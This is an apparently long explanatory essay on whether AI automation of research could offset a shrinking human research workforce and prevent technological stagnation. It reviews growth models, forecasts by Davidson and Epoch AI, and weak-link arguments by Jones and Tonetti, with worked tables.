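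Such estimates deserve caution. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. But people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, so a company's survey of its own staff is poor evidence of a speedup. Even a large gain for programmers would not carry over to scientists who spend most of their week waiting for cells to grow.

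### Why productivity statistics show little

If AI were already replacing large numbers of researchers, the effect might be visible in the economy. The economist Jason Furman finds little sign of this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimates that building data centers has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when the accompanying stock market boom is included. These increases come from spending on AI, not from new ideas or from people getting more done. Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

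Companies' use of AI shows a similar pattern. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets only 65 percent of the requirements. If so, the gains should grow quickly as more tasks reach the point where nobody has to check the work.

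These statistics are fairly good evidence that AI has not yet transformed ordinary work. They are much less useful for judging how much research AI does, because even a large change in research would barely affect them at first. Suppose technology is growing 1 percent a year and AI raises the world's research effort by 10 percent. With λ at 1, the growth law implies that technology growth would rise to 1.1 percent a year. Measured productivity growth varies from year to year by far more than 0.1 percentage points, so nobody would notice the change for a long time.

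Doubling research effort would raise the level of technology only 1 percent above its previous path after a year, even if companies could use each new idea immediately. In practice, they need time to test products and build factories. AI could therefore take over a large share of research years before the effect appeared in national statistics.

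## Growth models in which AI replaces human labor

If AI could do all the work that people do, including research, most economic growth models would predict faster growth, perhaps above 30 percent a year. Analyses of these models usually estimate the chance of such explosive growth. Avoiding stagnation requires much less growth, since an economy growing 2 percent a year is neither explosive nor stagnant. So if there is a 70 percent chance that growth never explodes, the chance of stagnation is far lower. The models are still useful for studying stagnation because they show what happens to research once output can pay for more researchers.

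### Restarting the loop with AI workers

Davidson bases the case for explosive growth on the chance that AI could restart a loop that stopped around 1880, in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any human job at lower cost. Spending output on more robots would then add to the workforce, as extra food once did.

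The strength of this loop depends on returns to scale. If a country copied every factory, with all its machines and workers, its output would double. If its technology also became twice as good, output would quadruple, because all the factories can use the same ideas. Doubling every input, including technology, thus more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. When all the inputs can be accumulated, reinvesting output increases them, which raises output more than proportionally, and growth speeds up.

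For example, suppose AI systems do all the work, and output equals the level of technology times the number of systems. The economy spends a fixed share of output on new systems. At first their number grows 4 percent a year and technology grows 1 percent. As in the earlier examples, λ is 1 and β is 3, and research effort rises in proportion to the number of systems.

| Years | Technology (start = 1) | AI systems (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Growth of output |
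|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 percent |
| 50 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 10 percent |
| 75 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 20 percent |
| 87.5 | 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 40 percent |

When AI replaces human researchers, ideas still get harder to find just as quickly, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

Each doubling of growth takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives infinite output after 100 years. Some critics reject such models for this reason. Davidson replies that every model applies only within limits, and that this one could describe growth well until the economy hit physical constraints.

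The Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a general condition for growth to speed up. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input except technology rises 1 percent. Growth accelerates if

d + λ/β > 1

They take λ/β to be about 0.32, based on work by Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates only if d exceeds 0.68. If machines can be accumulated but workers cannot, d is only about 0.3, and growth does not accelerate. If AI allows labor to be accumulated too, d could be close to 1, well above the threshold. This also supports Davidson's view that the long acceleration ended because of the demographic transition, not because ideas became harder to find.

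### Roodman's extrapolation

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. According to Davidson, the model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Its central path reaches infinite output in 2047.

Davidson does not trust these dates by default, because the model in effect assumes that more output still produces more people. The model has overpredicted growth ever since that stopped being true. Its median prediction for 2019 was 7.1 percent, more than twice the actual rate. AI that replaced human workers would make the assumption realistic again, and Davidson would rely on this kind of model only in that case. The 2043 date is therefore not evidence that such AI will exist by then.

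Davidson also built a simpler model that gives more weight to recent data and treats slow growth in one period as a sign of slow growth in the next. Whenever world output rises by a factor of 1.6, the model multiplies the growth rate by a randomly chosen change from the historical record. The median date for explosive growth moves to 2093, and in 15 percent of runs explosive growth never happens. This model doesn't correct for the broken link between output and population either, so 2093 is probably too early for a world without AI workers. The two models use much the same history, yet their median dates are 50 years apart, which is a good reason not to take either date seriously.

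### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson's probability of more than 10 percent for explosive growth by 2100 comes from multiplying two lower bounds, 30 percent for AI arriving in time and one third for its then causing explosive growth. An appendix to Davidson's report gives best guesses instead, and these are much higher. The AI in question is a "virtual worker", which can do anything that a top-quality employee could do remotely. Davidson assumes it must arrive by about 2080, because in some models growth takes decades to reach 30 percent. Three sources give different chances of that:

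- Cotra's framework, after Davidson's adjustments: 50 percent, with a weight of 0.7
- surveys of AI researchers: 45 percent, with a weight of 0.15
- Davidson's own reference classes: 15 percent, with a weight of 0.15

The weighted average is 44 percent, which Davidson rounds to 45.

If the virtual worker arrives in time, Davidson sees an 80 percent chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it, for a combined chance of 60 percent. If it does not arrive in time, Davidson gives only a 2 percent chance that something else, such as running human minds on computers, would make growth explode. If growth does not explode, the chance of slow growth is 65 percent. Davidson starts from 75 percent confidence in semi-endogenous growth models and subtracts 10 points because more limited AI might still raise growth.

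Following each branch to its end gives the probabilities in the table. The growth rates are for world output per person.

| | Above 30 percent | 5 to 30 percent | 1.5 to 5 percent | Below 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker by 2080 (45 percent) | 60 percent | 16 percent | 11 percent | 13 percent |
| No virtual worker by 2080 (55 percent) | 2 percent | 0 | 34 percent | 64 percent |
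| Overall | 28 percent | 7 percent | 24 percent | 41 percent |

The overall figures match Davidson's rounded ones of 30, 8, 25 and 40 percent. This calculation counts a bottleneck that stops growth below 5 percent as ordinary growth. The 40 percent for slow growth is compatible with the report's summary, which gives "at least 25 percent."

The two rows show that Davidson considers slow growth almost five times as likely without a virtual worker as with one. In the main text, Davidson writes that without this kind of AI he is "most inclined to expect sub-exponential growth", meaning growth that keeps slowing down.

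Davidson takes the lowest category to mean growth of less than about 1 percent a year at the frontier, which includes slow growth as well as stagnation. At 0.9 percent a year, incomes would still double every 77 years. The 64 percent is therefore an upper limit on Davidson's probability of stagnation without AI, and the real figure for this century could be far lower.

The 13 percent chance of slow growth with AI is more doubtful. It comes entirely from futures in which a virtual worker exists but does not tend to cause explosive growth. For these, Davidson reuses the 65 percent chance of slow growth from a world without impressive AI. But a virtual worker could do research, which would remove the main reason to expect slow growth. In a footnote, Davidson partly concedes this and splits these futures evenly between slow and ordinary growth, which lowers the estimate to 10 percent. Even that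 seems high unless people decide not to use the AI.

Davidson warns that his estimates are not robust, and that on another day he could have put the probability of explosive growth at 15 or 60 percent instead of 30. The estimates also rely on an outdated AI forecast. Davidson gave a 45 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080, while the expert panel surveyed in 2026 gave about a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2065.

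### Epoch AI's review of the arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu examine three arguments for explosive growth. Increasing returns are the first. Their second argument needs no technological progress at all, because the number of AI workers could grow very quickly by itself. In a simple model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they calculate that matching one would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. The condition then holds if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have done.

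This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If a brain performs ten times as much computation as assumed, which is near the top of the range considered, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. But if hardware prices keep halving every 2.5 years, such a worker would cost $15,000 about eight years later. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

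Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that automation could cause a huge one-time rise in output. On middling assumptions, automating 90 percent of tasks could eventually make output 100 times larger. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year over that period, even if it later returned to normal. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments because the rise could easily take much longer.

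They then rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 percent, and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent. Their ratings concern only explosive growth, so the last column goes beyond their review.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Could it also lead to stagnation? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | Unlikely | Yes, if it kept AI out of research everywhere |
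| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Not soon |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Only if human research effort falls faster |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | Unlikely | Yes, if it is useless for research |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | Unlikely | No |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Yes, if it gets hard enough |
| People prefer goods and services from humans | Very unlikely | Hardly, since research needs no human touch |
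| Earlier technologies did not speed growth up | Very unlikely | No, they helped keep it at 2 percent |
| Physical limits restrict growth | Very unlikely | Not for a very long time |

Slow automation can prevent explosive growth without causing stagnation. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of world output growing 10,000-fold over 80 years, which would not count as explosive but is about 12 percent a year, faster than China grew during its boom. Limits on land and energy also leave plenty of room for growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use.

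The objection that matters most for stagnation is regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt regulation could hold AI back for many decades, because the gains from using AI would be enormous and the cost of training it would keep falling. They compare such regulation to Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial technology to itself. Britain banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the government eventually gave up. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Britain was trying to stop other countries from using machines it used itself, whereas governments that feared AI would all have a reason to restrict it.

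The nine ratings add up to more doubt than any one of them suggests. If each "unlikely" objection has a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, each "very unlikely" one has a 5 percent chance, and all are independent, the chance that none does is

0.8^5 × 0.95^4 = 27 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they think the objections are correlated. If AI is extremely good at solving problems, for instance, it will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AGI arrives this century, by which they mean a probability of 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything under 20 percent unreasonably low.

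This agrees well with Davidson's 60 percent, although readers of Erdil and Besiroglu's review might not notice, because they report Davidson's estimate as 30 percent conditional on advanced AI existing. In Davidson's appendix, the 30 percent already includes the chance that it never does. In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu also give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. That is a stronger claim than their conclusion, because it leaves little chance that AI will fail to arrive.

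### Benjamin Jones's objections

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review Davidson's report. One reviewer, the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones of the Empty Planet result), found growth of 30 percent very unlikely but did not give a probability.

He first objected to the argument that growth could rise tenfold again because it once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent. The ratio depends on very poor data about the distant past. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and by the same argument it could reach 300 percent. History shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out the 3 percent growth that came later. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30 percent growth is impossible, but it gives little reason to expect growth that fast.

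Benjamin Jones mainly objected that growth depends on what an economy is still bad at. In 2018, one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Productivity gains like this made food so cheap that agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a few percent, so further improvements in farming now add little to growth. Computing has become more than 30 percent cheaper each year, yet economic growth has not sped up. AI might likewise shrink the share of the economy taken up by the tasks it masters, leaving growth to depend on the tasks it can't do.

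Some goods also don't improve much when there are more machines. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Much faster travel would take new inventions. Research has bottlenecks too, because theories need evidence. An AI physicist that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait years for people or robots to build one.

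Davidson answered that output could rise a great deal without new inventions. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people spent more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would require a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. Benjamin Jones replied that this would be a different kind of growth, in which poor people and countries catch up with rich ones. AI would have to overcome whatever keeps them poor, such as corruption and civil conflict.

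This exchange matters because stagnation concerns the technological frontier. AI doctors, teachers and engineers could make the world economy grow very fast for decades by spreading what rich countries already have. If AI added nothing to research, the frontier could stagnate during that time. Explosive growth in world output would therefore not quite prove that technology was still advancing, although AI that could do all those jobs could presumably do research as well.

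They also disagreed about how much partial automation would raise incomes. Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson used a different standard value for how easily some tasks can substitute for others and found a fourfold increase. By the end, Benjamin Jones accepted that a decade or so of 30 percent growth was more plausible than a century of it.

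His objections to sustained explosive growth are strong, but only the bottlenecks in research matter much for stagnation. Even so, waiting years for a collider would slow discovery without ending it.

### Models of automated research

Newer papers concentrate on AI that improves AI. If the number of computer chips is fixed, software that runs twice as efficiently lets twice as many AI researchers work at once. Research effort R then rises in proportion to the quality of software, A, and the growth law becomes

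g_A = α A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past growth rates because, under steady growth, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For software progress to speed up, software must therefore have improved faster than research effort grew. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that it probably has. For the economy as a whole, the ratio is only about 0.32, so better ideas alone could not produce explosive growth.

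Two later works question how much this test can show. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can be done at the same time might slow the process. A million AI researchers cannot finish a month-long experiment in a day if each step depends on the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard models for measuring research in a single unit of efficiency. Making an AI system ten times cheaper to run provides ten times as much work for the same money, but only on tasks the system can already do. If research also requires tasks that only humans can do, cheaper AI will not replace human researchers on those tasks.

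Explosive growth limited to software would not by itself keep medicine or energy technology advancing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

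The six-year figure is not a forecast, because the simulation starts from research that is already automated. The 5 percent figure is more relevant to stagnation, because it suggests that AI might keep technology advancing without replacing most chemists or biologists. However, this result depends on how much improvements in software help other fields.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how spending on AI leads to economic growth, and anyone can run the model online. Users choose inputs such as how much computing power full automation would take, how quickly research improves chips and software, and how hard it is to build new factories. The model then calculates how much to invest in AI each year. Its outputs include world output and consumption, the size of the largest AI training run, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

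*GATE* can show which assumptions lead to fast growth, but it can't give a probability of stagnation. It assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. Investors in the model can doubt this assumption, but it always holds. The model also omits all technological progress outside AI and AI's contribution to general research. Epoch AI notes that the second omission may make the model's growth figures too low. That omission is more serious for estimating stagnation, because AI that does research would keep technology advancing.

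### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Economists have generally expected much less growth than these models allow. The survey of growth experts that Davidson reviewed did not mention AI, and no participant gave even a 10 percent chance that income per person would grow by more than 6 percent a year on average until 2100.

Charles Jones has since considered very capable AI directly in *AI and Our Economic Future*, where he calls it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate if machines can do every task a person can. He expects weak links, the steps in production that hold up all the others, to delay this acceleration. An earlier version of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), says that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*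 (2026) repeats his comparison with computers, which are about 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early 1970s, although their users' productivity has grown by nowhere near as much.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify this argument with a model fitted to American data. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. A summary of their Markus' Academy talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth.

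Jones and Tonetti's scenarios vary enormously. In one, cited by Coey in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and an explosion in growth might become detectable only after 2100. In the fastest, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor considers even this too slow and expects at least 30 percent. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

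The slow scenario would disappoint most AI companies, but it does not imply stagnation. Falling population alone would probably not push growth at the frontier below 0.1 percent until at least the late 2180s. An acceleration that began early in the next century would therefore still prevent stagnation, provided that AI was by then doing research and not only producing existing goods more cheaply. Economists and AI researchers may disagree by a factor of ten about growth in 2040 and still agree that AI would eventually prevent stagnation.

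## How much automation would prevent stagnation

AI can prevent stagnation while doing only a fraction of all research. In a simple formula, machines that do a tenth of research can make up for a human research workforce that shrinks 1 percent a year. But the formula assumes that machines and people can replace each other fairly easily. If they can't, automating even half of research, and then no more, would only postpone stagnation.

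### The break-even share

Let C be machine capacity, meaning the computers, robots and software available for research, and L the number of human researchers. If machines do a share a of the tasks and people do the rest, research effort is

R = C^a L^(1−a)

The growth rate of effort is then the average of the two growth rates, weighted by a and 1 − a. As an illustration, suppose L falls 1 percent a year and C grows 10 percent. Effort grows by

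10a − (1 − a) = 11a − 1 percent a year

which is zero when a is 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 45 percent, effort grows 4 percent a year, about as fast as it has grown since 1950. The table adds what the growth law implies for technology in the long run if β is 3.

| Share of research tasks automated | Growth of research effort | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 percent | 0 |
| 9 percent | 0 | 0, approached very slowly |
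| 23 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 36 percent | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| 45 percent | 4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 3.3 percent |

Even complete automation raises technology growth only to 3.3 percent a year in this example. The explosive growth that Davidson studied would require machine capacity to grow faster and faster, but steady growth of 10 percent is more than enough to avoid stagnation.

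Holding effort constant doesn't hold growth constant, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If technology starts out growing at rate g, its growth after t years of constant effort is

g / (1 + βgt)

With β at 3 and break-even automation, which just offsets the decline in researchers, growth falls from 2 percent to about 0.36 percent after 75 years and to 0.1 percent after 317 years. Without any automation, and with researchers declining 1 percent a year, growth would fall to 0.1 percent after 131 years. Break-even automation therefore delays that point by nearly two centuries, but keeping growth at 0.5 percent permanently requires automating nearly a quarter of research.

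These shares depend heavily on the assumed growth of machine capacity. If it grew 3 percent a year instead of 10, machines would have to do 25 percent of research to hold effort constant, and if it grew 1 percent, they would have to do half. Recent growth has been much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But that growth comes from an investment boom, and spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever. Even 10 percent a year would multiply capacity more than a thousandfold in 75 years. Most of that increase would have to come from better and cheaper machines, which require research to develop.

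### When people and machines cannot replace each other

The simple formula implausibly allows research effort to grow without limit, given enough machines, even if almost nobody is left to do the human tasks. Under this formula, a laboratory with a million computers and one scientist would be enormously productive, even if the scientist had to approve every experiment.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. (This σ is unrelated to the one in Jones's formula for a shrinking population.) Suppose wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of machines. If firms respond by using 1 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1, as the simple formula assumes. If the increase is smaller, the elasticity is below 1 and the two inputs are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable.

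At GovAI's webinar, Benjamin Jones explained why an elasticity of 1 fits history badly. It implies that the share of national income that goes to machines equals the share of tasks they do. Automation should then have raised machines' share of income a lot during the twentieth century, but that share stayed roughly steady. He therefore built a model with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones in which every task is essential and the elasticity is below 1. Work becomes cheaper when machines take it over, and its share of the economy shrinks, as farming's did, so more spending goes to work that people still do. In one simulation, machines take over almost all tasks over five centuries, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of income at the end.

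*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same kind of model to AI research. As long as machines are plentiful enough to do all their own tasks, research effort is

R = [a^(1/σ) C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

R = 1 / (a²/C + (1−a)²/L)

As C grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and effort approaches L/(1−a)². More machinery cannot raise effort above this limit, which falls in proportion to the number of people.

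The next table shows this for 45 percent automation, again with the number of researchers falling 1 percent a year and machine capacity growing 10 percent. It starts with 100 researchers, plus machines that do the work of another 82. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the starting values for research as a whole.

| Years | Human researchers | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
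|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 182 | 182 | 331 |
| 25 | 78 | 463 | 243 | 257 |
| 50 | 61 | 1,177 | 199 | 200 |
| 75 | 47 | 2,996 | 156 | 156 |
| 100 | 37 | 7,625 | 121 | 121 |

Setting σ to 0.5 and changing nothing else turns rapid growth in research effort into eventual decline. Effort peaks after about 20 years, returns to its starting level after 60, and then shrinks 1 percent a year, even though machine capacity is still growing 10 percent a year.

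How long automation delays stagnation depends on how much research machines take over. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is L/(1−a)^(1/(1−σ)). The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could do without machines, and how many years a 1 percent annual decline would take to erase the gain.

| Share automated once and for all | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 1.1 (9 years) | 1.1 (13 years) | 1.2 (19 years) |
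| 45 percent | 1.8 (59 years) | 2.3 (85 years) | 3.3 (119 years) |
| 95 percent | 20 (298 years) | 72 (426 years) | 400 (596 years) |

The first column shows the worst case, in which more work on one task can't make up at all for less work on another. Automation still helps, because it frees people to work on the remaining tasks. The formula assumes that they can all switch, which is optimistic, since a programmer can't easily take over from a surgeon who runs clinical trials. Even with that assumption, automating 9 percent of research, which was enough to hold effort constant in the simple formula, delays stagnation by less than 20 years, while automating 95 percent delays it by centuries.

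### How strong the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, which is low enough for weak links to limit total output. Studies of how firms replace workers with machines have found elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds because firms also automate new tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes machines look like better substitutes for workers than they are within a fixed set of tasks.

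They find further support in spending on computers. Computing has become far cheaper, yet the share of American business income going to information technology has fallen from around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3 percent. An input that could easily replace others should have taken a larger share of income as its price fell.

In their model, if machines became infinitely productive at half the work people are now paid for, output would rise by less than 20 percent. They also calculate that American business would have had 87 percent less productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks.

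The 87 percent estimate is uncertain. To measure how many tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a method they call heroic. Their estimate of the lost growth ranges from 57 percent to more than 100 percent with other elasticities. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the measured advantage of machines over people almost disappears in the business sector as a whole. The general claim that growth came from automating more and more tasks seems much more certain than the 87 percent figure.

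### Estimates for AI research

Elasticities for factories may be a poor guide to those for laboratories. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate one for research. It examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as wages rose and computing became cheaper between 2014 and 2024. If the firms responded by buying much more computing power per employee, staff and computing power must be good substitutes.

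Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of the elasticity. When they measured computing as raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means computing replaces researchers very easily. But AI models grew over the same period, so testing an idea on a model close to the largest in use took more and more computing. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all.

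The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. If that ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate.

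Even the pessimistic answer is less worrying for stagnation than it seems. Whitfill and Wu asked what happens soon after AI can replace all researchers, so they kept the amount of computing for experiments fixed. A shortage of computing could easily stop an explosion that would otherwise take two years, but over decades an economy can spend money to build more computers, whereas money can't fix a shortage of people once AI has failed to replace them.

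Productivity data from AI companies don't show the elasticity between human and machine tasks either. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) notes that the value of this increase depends on how much coding matters compared with thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues. In METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, the engineers become only about 2.8 times as productive. The simple formula gives the same figure if coding is half the job, since the square root of 8 is about 2.8.

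METR's result is almost the same for any elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are complements, engineers would have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have sped coding up more than eightfold to produce the code they merged. But extra code is then worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel. An accurate measurement of today's speedup would therefore be very weak evidence about whether human tasks will hold research back later.

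### Why continuing automation matters more

Machines have been taking over new tasks for centuries. If they keep doing so, the limit on research effort can rise even while the population falls. Assuming a fixed set of automated tasks is useful for showing the effect of a bottleneck, but it leaves out this trend.

If machines take over x percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling grows by about x/(1 − σ) percent a year, minus the decline in researchers. Offsetting a 1 percent annual decline requires an x of 0.5 if σ is 0.5, and 0.7 if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that x is about 1.7 for American business. If research were automated at that rate, with σ at 0.3 and machine capacity growing fast enough to keep up, effort could grow about 1.4 percent a year despite the 1 percent decline in researchers. With β at 3, technology would then grow almost 0.5 percent a year,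 which is slow but far from stagnant.

AI research seems to be getting automated much faster than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines the growing length of the tasks AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people. Its central inputs imply that better software alone removes about two thirds of the remaining tasks that only humans can do each year, more than a hundred times the pace needed to offset a shrinking population. However, the estimate assumes that AI can do any task below a certain length, and it comes from 96 tasks that are mostly about software, so it is poor evidence about chemistry or medicine.

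A more basic problem with extrapolating any of these rates for centuries is that automation itself requires new ideas. If a shrinking research force produces fewer of them, automation may slow down when it is most needed to sustain research. The past pace of automation may also have depended on a growing number of researchers.

Jones and Tonetti's model includes this feedback, and long-run growth in it depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are automated. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always have to do 5 percent of tasks, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which starts at 0.5 percent a year. People in the model improve only because of new ideas, so this remaining growth would also fade if the population shrank. In the version based on past business automation, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no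 one could tell from faster growth in 2060 which path the economy was on.

In between is the case where the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. The outcome then depends on Φ (phi), which measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce each other. If Φ is below 1, income per person in the long run grows at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With past business automation, Φ is 0.95. Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows 1 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent. If the population stops growing, the same formula gives zero.

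The model is less fragile than that suggests. With Φ so close to 1 and a constant population, growth of 2 percent would take more than 900 years to halve. If the population shrank 1 percent a year, a rough calculation from the model's equations suggests that growth would fall to 0.1 percent after about 290 years, compared with 131 in the Empty Planet model. Automation at its historical pace would therefore delay stagnation by about 160 years but not prevent it.

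Faster improvement in machines could prevent stagnation. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. With Φ above 1, growth explodes even if the population is constant. If the population shrinks 1 percent a year, growth must also start above Φ/(Φ − 1) percent, or about 1.9 percent, for the feedback loop to more than offset the decline. Growth in their fast version starts at 4.2 percent, well above that threshold. If growth had first faded to 1 percent, it would be too low, which is a reason to think that the same AI would help more if it arrived early than if it arrived late.

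### Experiments, rules and slow adoption

The formulas don't specify which tasks might stay human. Charles Jones mentions deciding which hypothesis to test as one possibility. This task would matter a lot if good choices remained scarce, though cheap machines could partly make up for bad choices by testing a thousand hypotheses where people would have picked ten.

Physical experiments, such as trials in patients, are harder to speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how strong the bottlenecks are. These factors can differ greatly between designing software and developing cancer drugs.

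But a long experiment delays a result without reducing the number of experiments that can run at once, and that number can keep growing if robots can build and operate laboratories. If the world could instead do only a fixed amount of experimental work each year, research effort would be constant, and growth would take three centuries to fall to 0.1 percent, as in the break-even case. Stagnation would come sooner only if experiments depended on something that shrinks with the population, such as human technicians or volunteers for trials.

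Regulation could create that kind of dependence. If the law requires a licensed person to approve every drug trial or sign off on every design, part of research stays human no matter what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish research that AI could do from research that it does, since rules or slow adoption might keep people in the job. In the table above, a rule that reserves 5 percent of tasks for people would still allow centuries of progress, provided that researchers could move into those tasks. Rules that kept AI out of most research would do far more damage.

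Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for permanent stagnation. Adoption is certainly slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But offsetting a 1 percent decline in researchers requires machines to take over less than 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Institutions that took a century to adopt a technology could still automate at that rate, unless they stopped adopting it altogether.

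Reorganizing the work can also remove a bottleneck that looks permanent. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers first tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The task stayed the same, but the part that needed a person changed completely. Similarly, a laboratory built around robots may not need anyone to carry samples between instruments, as a laboratory built around people does.

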